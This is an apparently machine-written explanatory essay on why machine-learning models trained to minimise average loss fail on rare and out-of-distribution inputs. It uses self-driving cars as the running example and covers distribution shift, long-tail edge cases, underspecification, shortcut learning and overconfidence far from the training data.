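# Why AI systems trained on average cases fail on unfamiliar inputs, and why this is dangerous in vehicles at speed

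## What does it mean for an input to fall outside the training distribution?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers use such models to spot pedestrians in camera images, read X-rays and steer cars. The models usually do well on inputs that resemble their examples. On inputs that don't, they can make serious errors, often without any warning, and in a moving car an error can cause a collision within seconds. Researchers call these unfamiliar inputs "out of distribution", a term from statistics.

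### A fitted function and the assumption behind it

At bottom a model is a function f. It takes an input x, say the pixel values of a camera image, and returns an output, say the label "cyclist" or a path for the car to follow. What it returns depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, millions or billions of them in a modern network. Training means adjusting those numbers. Engineers collect n examples, each an input x paired with the right answer y, and choose a loss, which is a penalty ℓ(f(x), y) for the gap between the model's output and that answer. A computer then nudges the parameters, over and over, in whatever direction lowers the average loss:

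(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the share of examples the model gets wrong.

Engineers already have the answers for the training examples, so what matters to them is how the system performs on inputs that arrive later. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that the average loss over the examples is used to estimate the expected loss over the whole population they came from. That population, called the training distribution, is the range of possible situations and how often each occurs. The estimate is a good guide to later inputs if there are many examples, each is drawn independently, and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

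Developers often assume that training examples are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call this the "closed-world assumption" in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Both parts of it are unreliable on the road. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames of one junction hold far less information than one frame each of a thousand junctions. The distribution also changes as soon as the car drives in a place or at an hour that the data collection missed.

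### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a model is trained on and the situations it is used in. The standard way to classify shifts is by which part of p(x, y) has changed, where p(x, y) is the probability of input x occurring with correct answer y.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and right answers, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian, though the pixels are different. A blurred lens or a loose camera mount will also shift the inputs, even in familiar places. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video-game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from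 the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to rely on it.

*Label shift* means that the frequencies of the classes, p(y), change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a detector might be trained in a suburb where one road user in a hundred is a cyclist, then used in a city where one in five is. Its parameters still reflect the suburb's frequencies, so for an unclear shape at the kerb it will favour "pedestrian" more than it should. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift, which would include the first electric scooters in a town.

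In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a car that has stopped at a red light with a clear road to its right may turn right in most of the United States, but generally not in New York City. The camera image can be identical in both places.

Moving a system to a new setting tends to mix these kinds of shift. Hodge and colleagues list a US car imported to the UK as a case of covariate shift, because the vehicles, weather and road layouts differ. It is also a case of concept shift, because the car must now keep left, so an image of an empty two-way road calls for a different position on the road.

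IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former safety adviser to the US highway safety agency, describes how a driverless car from the company Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model had also rejected correct readings from the car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses).

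No method can handle every possible shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives an example in which the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" swap places. An algorithm given only the images could not detect the swap, let alone correct for it. Every technique for handling shift therefore relies on some assumption about what stays fixed.

### Wet roads, dry roads and a man with a stop sign

The three kinds of shift describe whole distributions, but a car meets one situation at a time. For single situations, the safety engineer Phil Koopman gives a more useful picture in his essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He draws training data, perhaps about how slippery the road is, as dots on a flat chart, with one cluster from dry days and another from wet days. A new dot that lands inside a cluster is presumably fine, and Koopman is interested in the dots that land outside the clusters.

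A *damp road*, with no puddles left after rain, falls between the clusters. The model has examples on either side of it but none nearby, so it may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily. A *frozen or flooded road* is far from all the training examples, so the model may have no basis for extrapolating.

People grasp both of those easily, and the usual response is to get more data. Koopman thinks a *legitimate event that is too rare to have been sampled* is trickier. Dry pavement is sometimes slippery, because someone has spilled oil or sand on it. Such roads belong to the very world that the dry-day data is supposed to represent, and the sample just happens to contain none. His comparison is with a lottery. Suppose you study a million Powerball tickets to learn what the game pays. The odds of the grand prize are 1 in 292,201,338, so the chance that your million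 tickets include a winner is about a third of one percent, and you would probably conclude that the prize doesn't exist. Severe crashes are rare per mile in much the same way. (Even if a few such events do get into the data, they hardly move the average loss.)

Strictly speaking, then, the oil slick is inside the training distribution and only outside the training *data*. More dry-day driving will eventually provide an example of an oil slick but never one of a frozen road, so the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. It makes no difference to how a model trained on neither handles them. Common usage ignores the distinction and calls an input out-of-distribution if inputs of its kind were absent or nearly absent from the training examples.

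The remaining case is *a new combination of familiar things*. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable stop sign, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The two images are almost the same, and the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A hundred ordinary objects make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, without counting the different ways the objects can be arranged.

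This creates the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman calls each one an "edge case", which he defines as something under-represented in the training data or missing from it. An edge case need not seem strange to a person. High-visibility vests become one if the data-collection cars avoid construction zones. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

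That definition is good, but Koopman then stretches it to cover every mistake by a self-driving car that isn't caused by an equipment defect. This seems too broad, because calling a mistake an edge case would then no longer explain it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that networks make mistakes on inputs that closely resemble their training data.

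### From sensor data to motion

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of a self-driving car as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar supply readings, and a localisation module places the car on a map. Perception finds and classifies the objects around the car, and prediction estimates where they will be over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a path, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. An end-to-end model replaces the separate perception, prediction and planning modules with one trained network. Its training typically starts with imitation learning, in which it learns to copy the recorded actions of human drivers.

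Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end driving systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The label is loose, though. Guan, Liu and colleagues note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that many end-to-end systems still contain explicit lanes, objects and safety filters. These systems count as end to end because their training ties all the parts to the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo takes a middle approach. Its system combines large models, joined by learned connections, with a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

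Systems also differ in who is responsible. The international standard, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, sorts them into levels by the roles of the human and the machine. With driver assistance (Level 2), the car may steer and brake for an entire trip, but a human remains responsible and has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless robotaxi (Level 4) has no such person, so it needs its own fallback for when it can't continue safely, such as slowing, stopping or asking someone remote for help.

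A Level 4 system is limited to its operational design domain, meaning the places, road types, weather, times of day and other conditions that its makers designed it to handle. One domain might be a particular mapped district, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition of the term from the engineering body SAE.

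An input can fall within a car's design domain, the conditions in which its makers said it could drive, and still be outside the training distribution. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, and nobody promised that the car could read it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, so the safety claims cover it, but the model may never have learned it if only a handful of training images show it.

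In an *open-loop* test, the model runs on recorded driving, and its outputs have no effect on what comes next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. In a *closed-loop* test, in a simulator or on a road, the model's actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts half a metre to the left, the next image comes from a position where the human drivers in the training data seldom were. The model's own errors can therefore move its inputs outside the training distribution, and these errors can compound.

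### Where is the edge?

There is probably no line between inputs inside the training distribution and inputs outside it, and researchers have not agreed on one.

Unfamiliarity comes in degrees. Guérin and colleagues took a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cats, trucks and ships, and increased the brightness of its test images. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9% at successive levels of brightening. There is no natural cut-off in this series at which the images become out of distribution.

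On Koopman's chart, one could draw a boundary around the dots and call everything inside it familiar. The usual formal version of this boundary is the convex hull, which on a flat chart is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the dots. But an image is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions or more, one for each pixel value, and Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull. They cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, under which new points tend to land inside the hull only when the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d, or about 11 trillion for d = 100. By the hull test, practically every new image is outside, including all the ones that networks classify correctly.

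Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disagrees about where the test samples lie. He found that the activity in a network's last internal layer occupies only a few dimensions, and that most test samples do lie inside the hull in that smaller space. But he also found that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be the criterion that matters, so both sides agree that the hull is a poor guide to which inputs a model will get right.

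Another definition calls an input unfamiliar if the training distribution gives it a low density, but D'Angelo and Henning (2021) warn in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that such a threshold can accept inputs from regions where samples essentially never occur. In a 100-dimensional bell curve, for example, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all samples lie about ten standard deviations away because there is far more volume at that distance. A density threshold would therefore accept the centre point, even though it is unlike almost everything the distribution produces.

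Guérin and colleagues mention a definition under which a set of images is out of distribution for a given model if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a chosen threshold. This is unambiguous once the threshold is set. But it applies only to sets of images, and only after someone has checked the model's answers, so it can't be used to classify the single image in front of a moving car.

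## Why does a model that is right on average fail in rare situations?

A rare situation has very little influence on training, even when the data clearly include it, because training minimizes the average loss and rare situations make up few of the examples in that average.

### How little a rare scene weighs

Sort the training examples into K kinds of situation. Let p₁ be the share of examples that belong to the first kind and L₁ the mean loss on them, and so on for the rest. The average loss is then

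p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + p_K L_K

so each kind counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose the loss is the error rate, and one scene in 100,000 shows a person lying in the road. A model that gets every one of those scenes wrong has an error rate only 0.001 percentage points higher than a model that gets them all right. If the model also gets 1% of ordinary scenes wrong, cutting that to 0.999% would improve the average by about as much as learning to recognise people lying in the road.

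The same factor of 1/100,000 shrinks the rare scene's effect on the parameters. In practice, the model trains on small batches of examples. With 256 examples per batch, only about one batch in 390 contains such a scene, and the batches in between can undo what the model learned from it.

Training a model to do well on average doesn't always make it neglect rare cases. Most training losses aren't capped at 1 per example, as an error rate is, so a confidently wrong answer can count for more than an ordinary mistake. A large network may also have enough parameters to fit both its common and rare examples. But it can fit a few recorded scenes of a person lying in the road by memorising them, which won't necessarily help it in a new scene.

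A test score also hides failures in rare situations, because those situations count for little in the average. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy into its accuracy on well-covered situations and its accuracy on situations with few examples, each weighted by how often it occurs. As a made-up example, a model that is right 99% of the time in the well-covered 95% of situations and 60% of the time in the other 5% has an overall accuracy of about 97%.

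### The average of two safe paths

Models fail in rare situations partly because they have few examples to learn from, but even with unlimited data, a model can achieve the lowest possible average loss and still produce an output that would be unsafe for a car to act on.

Suppose a mattress is lying in the middle of the road. Half of the recorded drivers pass 2 m to the left of it and half pass 2 m to the right. An engineer trains a planner to output one number, a, which is the car's sideways distance from the mattress, and uses squared error as the loss. The average loss is

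½(a − 2)² + ½(a + 2)² = a² + 4

which is smallest at a = 0. Driving straight into the mattress scores 4, while either of the paths that people actually took scores 8. More data won't help, because the calculation already uses the exact proportions. Penalising the plain distance instead of its square doesn't help much either. Every path from 2 m left to 2 m right then scores the same, so the loss gives the planner no reason to avoid the mattress.

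Squared error is always lowest at the mean of the recorded answers. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes this as a known limitation of planners that learn by minimising the distance to a recorded path, including the early end-to-end systems UniAD and VAD. It does little harm on an open road, where nearly everyone follows the lane and the mean path is sensible. It matters more where some drivers go left and others go right, because they are often avoiding something in the middle, and the mean path can lead straight into it.

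The usual remedy is to have the model predict several paths, each with a probability. *CogDrive* (2025) trains such a model with a "winner takes all" rule, which updates only the predicted path whose endpoint is nearest to the recorded one, along with that path's probability. Say that early in training, one predicted path passes slightly to the left of the mattress and another slightly to the right. Each recorded pass on the left then moves only the left-hand prediction, and the two should settle near 2 m left and 2 m right.

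A diffusion model also avoids averaging. It turns random noise into a path in many small steps, and different noise can lead to a different path. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), repeated runs from the same starting position at a junction produced distinct left turns, right turns and straight paths. When the model also received a route, it followed the route and turned left.

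These methods help less than one might hope. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared diffusion planners with single-answer planners in closed-loop simulation. Diffusion reduced "dynamic" infractions, presumably those involving moving road users. But a single-answer planner that predicted path and speed separately had about the same overall success rate as a diffusion planner that didn't, because the two failed in different ways. Combining diffusion with separate prediction gave the highest success rate.

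### When the likeliest answer costs too much

A planner with several options has to pick one. Picking the most probable option leads to the fewest mistakes, but it is the best rule only if all mistakes are equally serious.

Suppose a model gives a 3% chance that a dark shape ahead is a pedestrian and a 97% chance that it is a shadow. Let hitting a pedestrian cost 1,000 and braking for a shadow cost 1. The expected costs are

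driving on: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30
braking: 0.97 × 1 = 0.97

Braking has about 31 times less expected harm than not braking, even though "shadow" is by far the more likely label. Given the harm assigned to each mistake, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A car that acts on the most likely label would not brake until the chance passed 50%.

The decision now depends on very small probabilities, and the model needs many examples to tell a 0.05% chance from a 0.2% chance. The penalty assigned to each outcome is also a matter of judgement. For example, braking hard with a lorry close behind should have a penalty greater than 1.

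Some planners account for risk across several predicted futures. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) takes several possible paths for another vehicle and searches for a plan that keeps the probability of a collision below a limit. A more cautious variant factors in how bad the worst outcomes are as well as how often they occur. When its plans broke the safety constraint, they did so by a smaller margin than the other variants' plans, but it took 4.25 seconds to produce a plan, far too long in traffic. In one test case, every variant's plan ended in a collision.

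In the mattress example, the mean action is to hit the mattress, and the most likely action is to pass it on one side. The least harmful action might be to stop, which no driver in the data did.

### The chance of something new

Besides rare situations that appear in the data, the long tail contains kinds of situation that have never appeared there, and estimates of its size depend heavily on who is measuring. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a collection of difficult driving scenes from Waymo, an automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the driving it examined, which implies a total of roughly 7 million miles. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of what the search had found, leaving 0.03% of the driving.

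*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) defines the long tail much more broadly. It ranks kinds of driving by how common they are in a standard dataset, takes the most common ones until they cover 80% of the data, and treats the rest as long tail. All night driving counts as long tail because 88% of the scenes in the dataset are from daytime. Overtaking and changing lanes count too. This definition is a poor guide to which situations are dangerous, though it may be a sensible way to balance a dataset.

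Neither method counts the kinds that nobody has recorded yet. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that in real traffic a new type of scenario can always appear. Surprisingly, one can still estimate how likely that is. The method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Let n be the number of events recorded so far and f₁ the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is

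f₁ / n

If a fleet of cars has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 400/10,000, or 4%. This works because any event in the log, had it arrived last, would have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log. That is true of 400 of the 10,000 events.

The estimate is also quite accurate. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n events, so with 10,000 events the typical error is no more than 0.8 percentage points. But the proof assumes independent events from an unchanging distribution, and a fleet's log won't quite satisfy either condition.

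The answer also depends on how finely one sorts the events. Pal and colleagues took data from motion sensors worn by two people and sorted them into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds by adding the tilt of the sensor, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. Finer sorting left more of the data in thinly covered kinds. In another set of wearable data, sorted more finely still, about 95% of the data fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and they take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning in use. This seems too strong. If you spread 275 admissions over a long list of diagnosis codes, most codes will have only a handful of cases, whatever else is true of hospitals. (Their calculation also used raw frequencies instead of the Good-Turing estimate, so it gave kinds with no examples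 a probability of zero.)

### A hundred surprises or a hundred thousand

Koopman's argument about heavy tails shows why it matters how many kinds of rare situations there are. His *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and its makers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises.

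Suppose a car meets a surprise once every 1 million miles, and engineers test it for 1 billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they see only about 1% of the kinds. Even if they fix every one they see, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

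Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which world they are in, but not the overall rate of surprises, which is the same in both. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind appears just once in the log, so the estimate is close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, nearly every kind in the log appears just once, so the estimate is about 99%.

Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" on his slide about the real world. Real roads probably have some hazards that testing finds early and a remainder that thins out slowly. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even for a car that handles all the known ones. By 2026 Koopman was more definite, writing that the problem will likely not be solved in the foreseeable future.

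### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the problem comes from rarity itself, combined with the enormous number of variables in a traffic scene, and that the shape of the tail isn't essential. They disagree with Koopman less than it seems, because he is concerned with finding faults and fixing them one by one, where the number of kinds of fault matters most. Liu and Feng are concerned with what a network can learn from a stream of data, which depends on the share of the data that teaches anything about safety.

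We can call that share ρ. At each training step, the computer estimates which way to move the parameters by averaging the contributions of n examples. Liu and Feng assume that the contributions of ordinary examples average out to zero. These examples still add noise, because their contributions cancel only in the long run. If ordinary and critical examples are equally noisy, the variance of an estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that leaves out the ordinary examples. Liu and Feng's longer paper of the same name (2022) suggests one in a million as a possible value of ρ, which would make the variance at least a million times larger.

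The useful signal shrinks in proportion to ρ, while averaging over n examples reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. If critical events become ten times rarer, training therefore needs about a hundred times as many examples to find the right direction equally clearly. Leaving out the ordinary examples cuts this to about ten times as many, but someone still has to collect the data in which the rare events occur.

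Liu and Feng acknowledge that the assumption of equal noise is most plausible early in training. Later, ordinary scenes contribute less because the model handles them well, so the real penalty is probably smaller than the theorem suggests.

The value of ρ also depends on how well the car drives. Most of what can be learned about safety comes from crashes and near misses, and a better driver has fewer of them. According to the 2022 paper, average US drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, or about once every 530,000 miles. A car that is ten times safer crashes once every 5.3 million miles. Each round of improvement therefore leaves fewer of these events per mile to learn from in the next. This problem is separate from the number of miles needed to prove that the car has improved.

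Sometimes a model has to learn from a whole sequence of errors, which is much rarer than a single error. A car that misclassifies an object in one video frame may come to no harm, but several such errors in a row can be dangerous.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Engineers can give rare scenes more weight by *oversampling* them, for instance by showing the model each one 1,000 times as often. The person lying in the road then counts as if such scenes made up about 1% of the data. According to Liu and Feng, rebalancing methods of this kind usually cope only with imbalances of less than a thousand to one, whereas the imbalance in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. Repetition also adds no new information. If the data contain 20 people lying in the road, the model still sees only those 20 people in the same 20 poses.

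*Cost-weighted training* weights each error by the harm it would cause. In the pedestrian example, missing a pedestrian would count 1,000 times as much as braking for a shadow, so the model would learn to favour braking. This is clearly better than counting all errors equally, but it has the same difficulty with the 20 people.

*Worst-group training* changes the formula itself. Engineers divide the examples into groups, such as night, heavy rain and road works, and train the model to minimise the largest of the group losses:

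max(L₁, L₂, …, L_K)

The shares p₁, p₂ and so on no longer appear, so a group that makes up one scene in 100,000 counts as much as one that makes up half of them, if the model does worst on it. This solves the problem with the average in principle, but a loss measured on 20 examples is a poor guide to the loss on the next 20, and once the network has memorised the examples, the group no longer has the highest measured loss. Someone also has to choose the groups, and if every combination of ordinary objects gets its own group, most of the groups will be empty.

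None of these methods helps when a group is empty, because there is no loss to multiply by 1,000 or include in the maximum. Engineers would have to make up examples, which requires some idea of what the rare case will be. Koopman makes this criticism of both simulators and test tracks in his slides, because they only test things that somebody has thought of.

Automated search can do some of the work of finding dangerous situations. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a driving model against a second model, which can introduce a limited number of disturbances and learns to time them for when they are most likely to cause a crash. The second model may well find dangerous moments no engineer would have thought of, but it can only use the types of disturbance that the engineers gave it. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) describes a similar limit in other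 search methods, which often rely on a few hand-picked variables or on simplified models of traffic.

Failures are also harder to find in better driving systems. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that commercial planners fail far less often than standard driver models. Its specialised search found collisions, along with a set of underlying patterns that reproduced them in similar scenes. The method still needs a wider variety of scenes to avoid overfitting, and a way to keep the search from converging on too few kinds of failure.

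The best response is probably to train on more kinds of events. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes work by Liu's group that trains on near misses as well as crashes. In simulated testing, near misses are about a thousand times as common as crashes, and unlike crashes they include a manoeuvre that worked. Training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. However, a hazard that has caused neither a crash nor a near miss in the data adds nothing to this training.

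Retraining also has side effects. Liu describes a "seesaw problem", in which training fixes one fault, but another side of the same fault or an entirely new one appears. Guan and Li (2026) explain in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* that updating a model on dangerous scenarios can change its outputs in situations it already handled well. Their alternative leaves the original model unchanged and adds a correction only in states where the model would eventually crash on its own but recovery is still possible. This reduced safety incidents by 48% in simulations of urban driving. They say the method guarantees safety for recoverable disturbances, but the guarantee assumes that the system identifies recoverable states exactly, and in practice neural networks estimate them.

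Extra training examples sometimes don't fix even a known fault. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior hard to remove, though he calls this speculation.

People need far fewer examples. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training, and most have presumably never practised avoiding an unusual obstacle such as a mattress.

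## What does a model do with an input unlike anything it was trained on?

If none of a model's training examples shows a blocked road, the average loss does not depend on what the model does at one. Its behaviour there depends instead on the design of the network, the random numbers it started from, and whichever cues happened to work on its training examples.

### Many models fit the same data

A very small model is enough to show this. Suppose it has to set the brakes, from 0 (off) to 1 (full), using two inputs. Input o is 1 if something is blocking the lane and 0 if not. Input s is 1 if there is a warning sign and 0 if not. The model is

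brake = w₁o + w₂s

and training chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. On the roads where engineers collected the data, every obstacle had a warning sign and no sign stood alone. The right answer was 1 when both were there and 0 when neither was.

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these data perfectly and also score perfectly on test drives from the same roads. But when the car meets an obstacle without a sign, the model brakes with strength w₁, and the data determine only the sum of the weights, not w₁ itself.

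The random starting weights determine which final weights the model reaches. The two inputs are always equal in training, so each step changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays fixed. A run that starts with w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, and brakes at 70% for the obstacle without a sign. A run that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8, and brakes at 20%. Both models brake identically on the original roads, so tests there can't reveal this difference.

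D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently on other data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the corrupted ones.

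The networks also disagreed more about unfamiliar pictures. Two networks gave different labels to ordinary photographs about 25% of the time, and to photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings 51% of the time. Some of that increase is expected, because the networks got only 26% of the unusual photographs right, and two networks that are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. But the scores on the unusual photographs also varied more between networks than chance would explain, so some networks were better at them than others.

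### Why the easy cue wins

In the braking example both inputs were equally strong, but real cues vary in strength. A warning sign is bright, has a standard shape and looks much the same everywhere, while an obstacle could be almost anything. To represent this, let s be 10 instead of 1 when there is a sign, and start both weights at zero. Each training step now moves w₂ ten times as far as w₁, and training ends at w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101.

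The model still fits the data perfectly, but it now brakes at about 1% for an obstacle without a sign and at 99% for a sign without an obstacle. It has learned to rely on signs, although a model that relied on obstacles would have fitted the data just as well.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem, and they suspect that it affects animals and people too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) similarly reports that, as long as the classification is correct, networks tend to learn easy features, such as an image's background or texture, over the features of the object itself. The roadside detector that relied on a game engine's simple texture is a clear example.

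D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the first, a shortcut improves the average loss. If parked lorries often hide the obstacle but not the sign, then the best possible model for those roads has to use the sign, and every retrained copy will share the fault. In the second, the shortcut and the proper cue do equally well, as in the braking example, and copies trained from different seeds can rely on different shortcuts. Engineers could find the second kind of fault by training several copies and comparing them on unusual inputs, but this won't reveal the first kind, because every copy has the same fault.

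### Why confidence can rise with distance

Training doesn't determine what a model will output for such an input. But one common type of network has been proven to behave badly on inputs very far from its training data.

A classifier gives each class a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The usual method, called softmax, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The largest probability is the model's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

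The argument starts from the network's basic unit, the ReLU, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear formula, Vx + a, where x is the input. Because there are finitely many on-off patterns, the network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own V and a.

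Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it travels outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class k is

α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V for that class. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

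The argument holds whether or not the leading class is correct. It fails only in a region where two classes have identical rows in V, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to make networks less confident, only means that the input has to move further before the network reaches the same confidence.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly cover camera images, because a pixel can't be brighter than white, but they tried the construction on images anyway. They multiplied the pixel values in pictures of random noise until a network gave an answer with 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was only 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 28 for one that reads house numbers. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and all four networks they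 tested still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of the noise pictures.

Ordinary unfamiliar pictures produced a milder result. A network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks, had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of those things. Its average confidence was 80% on pictures of house numbers and 74% on pictures of classrooms, which belong to none of the ten classes. Confidence fell on unfamiliar pictures, which is why people try to use it to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it stayed far above the 10% that would result from giving all ten classes equal probability.

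Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding noise pictures to the training and penalising any confidence on them. This lowered the network's confidence on some unfamiliar pictures but had little or no effect on others. Average confidence fell from 82.5% to 10% on new noise and from 80% to 26% on the pictures of house numbers. It stayed at 76.4% on photographs of other unfamiliar objects and hardly changed on classrooms.

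The theorem also depends on the network's design. Many modern networks, including most transformers, contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the activity in a layer to a standard size. If an input grows a thousandfold, this step cancels most of the growth. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer is enough to keep the average output within limits, however far the input is from the training data. The proof is for infinitely wide networks, averaged over random starting weights. Their experiments on small networks agreed with it: networks without the layer continued their trend at the edge of the data in a straight line indefinitely, while those with it soon levelled off. A limited output can still be wrong, and if the network controls a vehicle's steering, the limits may include full lock.

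### Drifting towards one constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found something that seems to contradict Hein and colleagues. As inputs became less familiar, the outputs of their networks often moved towards a single constant. The constant was close to the best guess that a model could make without looking at the input at all, which is the value of c that minimises

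(1/n) × [ℓ(c, y₁) + ℓ(c, y₂) + … + ℓ(c, yₙ)]

For a classifier trained with the usual loss, this means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training examples. With ten equally common classes, that is 10% each. For a model trained with squared error, it means predicting the average of the training answers.

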